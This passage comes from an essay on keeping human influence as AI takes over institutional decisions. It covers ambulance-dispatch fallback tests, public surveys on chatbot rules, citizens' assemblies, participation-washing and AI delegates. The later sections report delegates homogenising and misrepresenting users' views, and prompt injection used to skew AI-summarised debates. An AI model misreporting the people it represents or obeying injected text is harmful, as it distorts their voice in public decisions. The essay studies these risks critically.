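On New Year's Day 2017, the London Ambulance Service's dispatch computers failed for nearly five hours, and staff had to use pen and paper. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations regularly assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which requires them to keep the necessary expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberating. They don't apply the idea to a particular public service, but a test at the London Ambulance Service could work as follows if AI took over the choice of which ambulance to send:

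1. Every three months, dispatchers would replay the calls from a real, busy shift in a training room, with the AI switched off. No patients would be at risk.
2. Assessors would compare the dispatchers' choices and response times with what happened on the day.
3. Managers would then have to change a rule, such as which of two patients gets the only free ambulance, without asking the AI supplier for help.
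4. If the results fell below a published minimum, the service could not automate further until it had trained more people.

Suppose 300 calls an hour need an ambulance at the busiest times and a dispatcher working by hand can handle fifteen. The service would need twenty dispatchers to replace the AI fully. If it had kept eight, they could handle 120 calls an hour, and the backlog would grow by 180. They could still cover the 100 most urgent calls if somebody had sorted the calls correctly. The service could use these figures to decide openly whether that was enough, instead of finding out during a failure.

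The third step, unlike the others, tests whether people can take back the decisions as well as the work. Dispatchers might be able to send ambulances by hand but not know how to revise the priorities they were following. Tests like this one are among the few ways to find out in advance whether a loss of influence would be permanent in Sienicki and Sienicki's sense.

The main difficulty is paying for skills that seem unnecessary. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* offers an economic model of why people may learn too little when AI gives good advice. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge that a community shares and specific knowledge of one's own situation. People who work to learn about their own situation also add a little to the shared knowledge. For example, a dispatcher who works out why ambulances are always late to one estate will probably tell her colleagues.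 If AI recommends what to do in each case, she has less reason to make that effort, so she does less of it and the shared knowledge shrinks.

The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative explains that people still gain from the advice itself, so the overall effect could be positive or negative. The model also doesn't show how large the loss would be in a real workplace. But it gives a reason for public funding, because an employer that pays for practice bears the whole cost while other employers share the benefit. A public ambulance service is a good place to start because no rival can take its patients by cutting the training budget, whereas a private delivery company would find it harder to keep twenty idle dispatchers.

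### Asking the public

None of these measures helps people who never had a part in the decisions. AI companies have tried to reach some of them by asking the public how chatbots should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Participants largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some of the parts they disagreed with.

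OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such surveys as a way to "help keep humanity in control" of how AI behaves. That is a lot to expect of a survey in which participants could influence how a chatbot answers but the company decided which changes to make. The survey also didn't cover whether to build a more powerful model, and broad agreement could hide a serious objection from a small group.

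In an earlier trial, in 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the country's mix of ages, sexes, incomes and regions, to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The resulting principles overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on them. In 2024, it added a principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, to the rules for its commercial models. This supports the argument from exclusion, since the principle came from outsiders. But the organisers kept proposals that people with differing opinions could agree on, so a concern that mattered to only one group was less likely to be included.

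Citizens' assemblies give people more time and information than surveys do. Organisers usually choose members by lot, adjust the selection for characteristics such as age and education, and let members question experts before making recommendations. In early 2024, Belgium brought together sixty randomly chosen residents for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe, and they presented their conclusions to ministers. Negotiators had already agreed the main content of the EU's AI Act, the most important European law on the subject, in December 2023, so the assembly could influence only later policy.

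Britain's People's Panel on AI had even less access. The campaign group Connected by Data recruited eleven members of the public in 2023 to follow events around the Bletchley Park summit, where governments and companies met without them. Nobody at the summit had to respond to the panel's recommendations.

Amsterdam's experiment with a welfare algorithm comes closer to participatory risk assessment, in which the people a system could harm help judge its dangers before it is used. The city wanted software to pick out benefit applications that needed investigation. It tested the software for bias and consulted its Participation Council, a standing body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. According to a 2025 investigation by *MIT Technology Review* and its partners, the council opposed the project, but the city ran a live trial anyway. In the trial, the software was biased in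 a different direction from before and performed no better than caseworkers, so the city abandoned it.

The council's opposition turned out to be sound, though the trial's failure doesn't prove that the council foresaw these particular faults. If the council had been able to stop the trial, some applicants would have avoided unnecessary investigations. But the city would also have had weaker evidence that the software didn't work, and a later administration might have revived it.

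### Consultation without power

The American planner Sherry Arnstein described this problem in 1969, when she arranged forms of citizen participation on a ladder with eight rungs. At the bottom, officials manipulate citizens into giving their approval. She considered consultation, the fourth rung, a form of tokenism because nothing guarantees that officials will act on what they hear. Citizens share or hold power only on the top three rungs. All the trials described earlier are some way below the top of the ladder.

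In 2020, Mona Sloane and her colleagues applied a similar criticism to machine learning and warned of "participation-washing". A company can invite people to comment on a product, use their unpaid advice to improve it, and then cite their involvement as evidence that the product is fair. The people who took part could be worse off than if they had refused, because the company can use their involvement to justify a decision they may have opposed.

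The political scientist Archon Fung has replied to Arnstein that more citizen control isn't always better. Consultation is sometimes the right tool, for instance when officials need information from residents but the decision also affects people elsewhere. Amsterdam's benefit recipients could reasonably claim a veto over being test subjects, but they have a weaker claim to set the city's whole welfare budget. A company could also fairly say that a survey that leads to some changes is better than no survey.

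The danger is greatest when a company or government presents a survey as shared control. One remedy is to give participants a limited power that matches what they know. A panel of tenants might delay a housing model for three months and require the city to test a suspected fault, without deciding whether the city could ever use AI. The panel would also need to meet before the city signed the contract, because afterwards it could usually recommend only minor changes. Officials would lose some speed and control, which is probably why such powers are uncommon.

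### AI delegates

Even people with a right to take part in decisions may not have time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that could represent people's interests accurately and keep up with faster, automated institutions. A mother who works nights could tell her delegate about her flat, and it could then respond to every relevant consultation, much as wealthy landlords already pay lobbyists to do.

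*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) tests whether AI can predict what people want. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, volunteers compared pairs of policies from a list of 67 in the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained several AI models on some of these choices and had them predict the rest. The models generally did better than a simple rule that left-wing voters always prefer the left-wing candidate's policies and right-wing voters the right-wing candidate's. So an AI delegate can pick up views that cut across party lines, though that rule is easy to beat. The models also only predicted choices between two listed policies, which is much easier than raising a problem that neither policy addresses.

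Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, tested AI delegates on a public website. Each agent interviewed its user, kept notes, and could then join debates without asking the user first. In a debate, it wrote an opinion on the user's behalf and ranked statements that might serve as the group's position. By the time the paper was written, 159 agents had submitted 2,404 opinions in 140 debates.

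The delegates' opinions tended to sound alike. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.745 when delegates wrote from their notes, compared with 0.649 when they first interviewed the user about the topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions opened with the same four words. Longer notes didn't make opinions more distinctive. The pattern suggests that the model's habits were replacing what users thought, though only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and people willing to do one may have had more distinctive views to begin with.

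Users could correct their agents at any time, and a weekly email invited them to. Only 8 of the 91 users in the relevant group revised an opinion. The others may have been satisfied or may not have looked. Low and colleagues point out that mistakes become harder to correct as an agent grows more active, because changing its notes doesn't fix the opinions it has already submitted. They warn that delegates could distort decisions while creating "the appearance of broad participation".

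They also found that statements acceptable to many agents tended to be vague, while statements specific enough for an official to act on were less representative. The second finding is shaky because the two AI judges disagreed. When they compared each statement with a standard summary, one preferred the specific statement only 26% of the time and the other preferred it 87% of the time. Given this disagreement, somebody needs to ask people whether the statements represent them.

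Errors that delegates share could do more damage than random ones. Suppose a million people use delegates to vote on a housing plan, and 510,000 of them support it. If the delegates misreport 3% of people on each side, the mistakes almost cancel out and the plan still wins, with about 509,400 votes. But if the delegates all run on one model that misreports 3% of supporters and no opponents, the plan gets about 494,700 votes and loses. Someone could also cause such errors on purpose. Gudiño-Rosero shows how prompt injection, in which an attacker writes text that an AI treats as an instruction, could amplify some opinions or suppress others in a debate that AI summarises.

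Reisman (2025) argues in *To Make Sure AI Advances Democracy, First Ask, ‘Who Does It Serve?’* that personal agents could protect democracy if they were loyal to their users. He wants regulation that puts users' interests ahead of the supplier's, open markets, and technical standards that let agents from different suppliers work together. These would reduce the risk of one company's model representing everyone. But loyalty can't restore influence that people had because institutions needed them. If a city no longer needs its tenants, it can ignore a loyal agent's objections to a rent rule as easily as it can ignore the tenants' own.

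Delegates could also increase the dependence they are meant to offset. If a million of them answered every consultation, officials would need AI to read the replies, and a tenant who wrote her own letter might struggle to get noticed. People who stopped following local decisions would become worse at judging whether their delegates had represented them well. They would also miss hearing from their opponents in debate, which sometimes changes people's minds.

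*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) proposes that AI help citizens express and understand one another's views instead of speaking for them. An assistant could interview the night-shift mother in her own language, ask what happened when she reported the damp, and show her the letter before sending it. It could also explain what her landlord had told the council. Each consultation would take her perhaps half an hour, so she would have to choose a few that mattered to her, and the city might have to pay her to take part.
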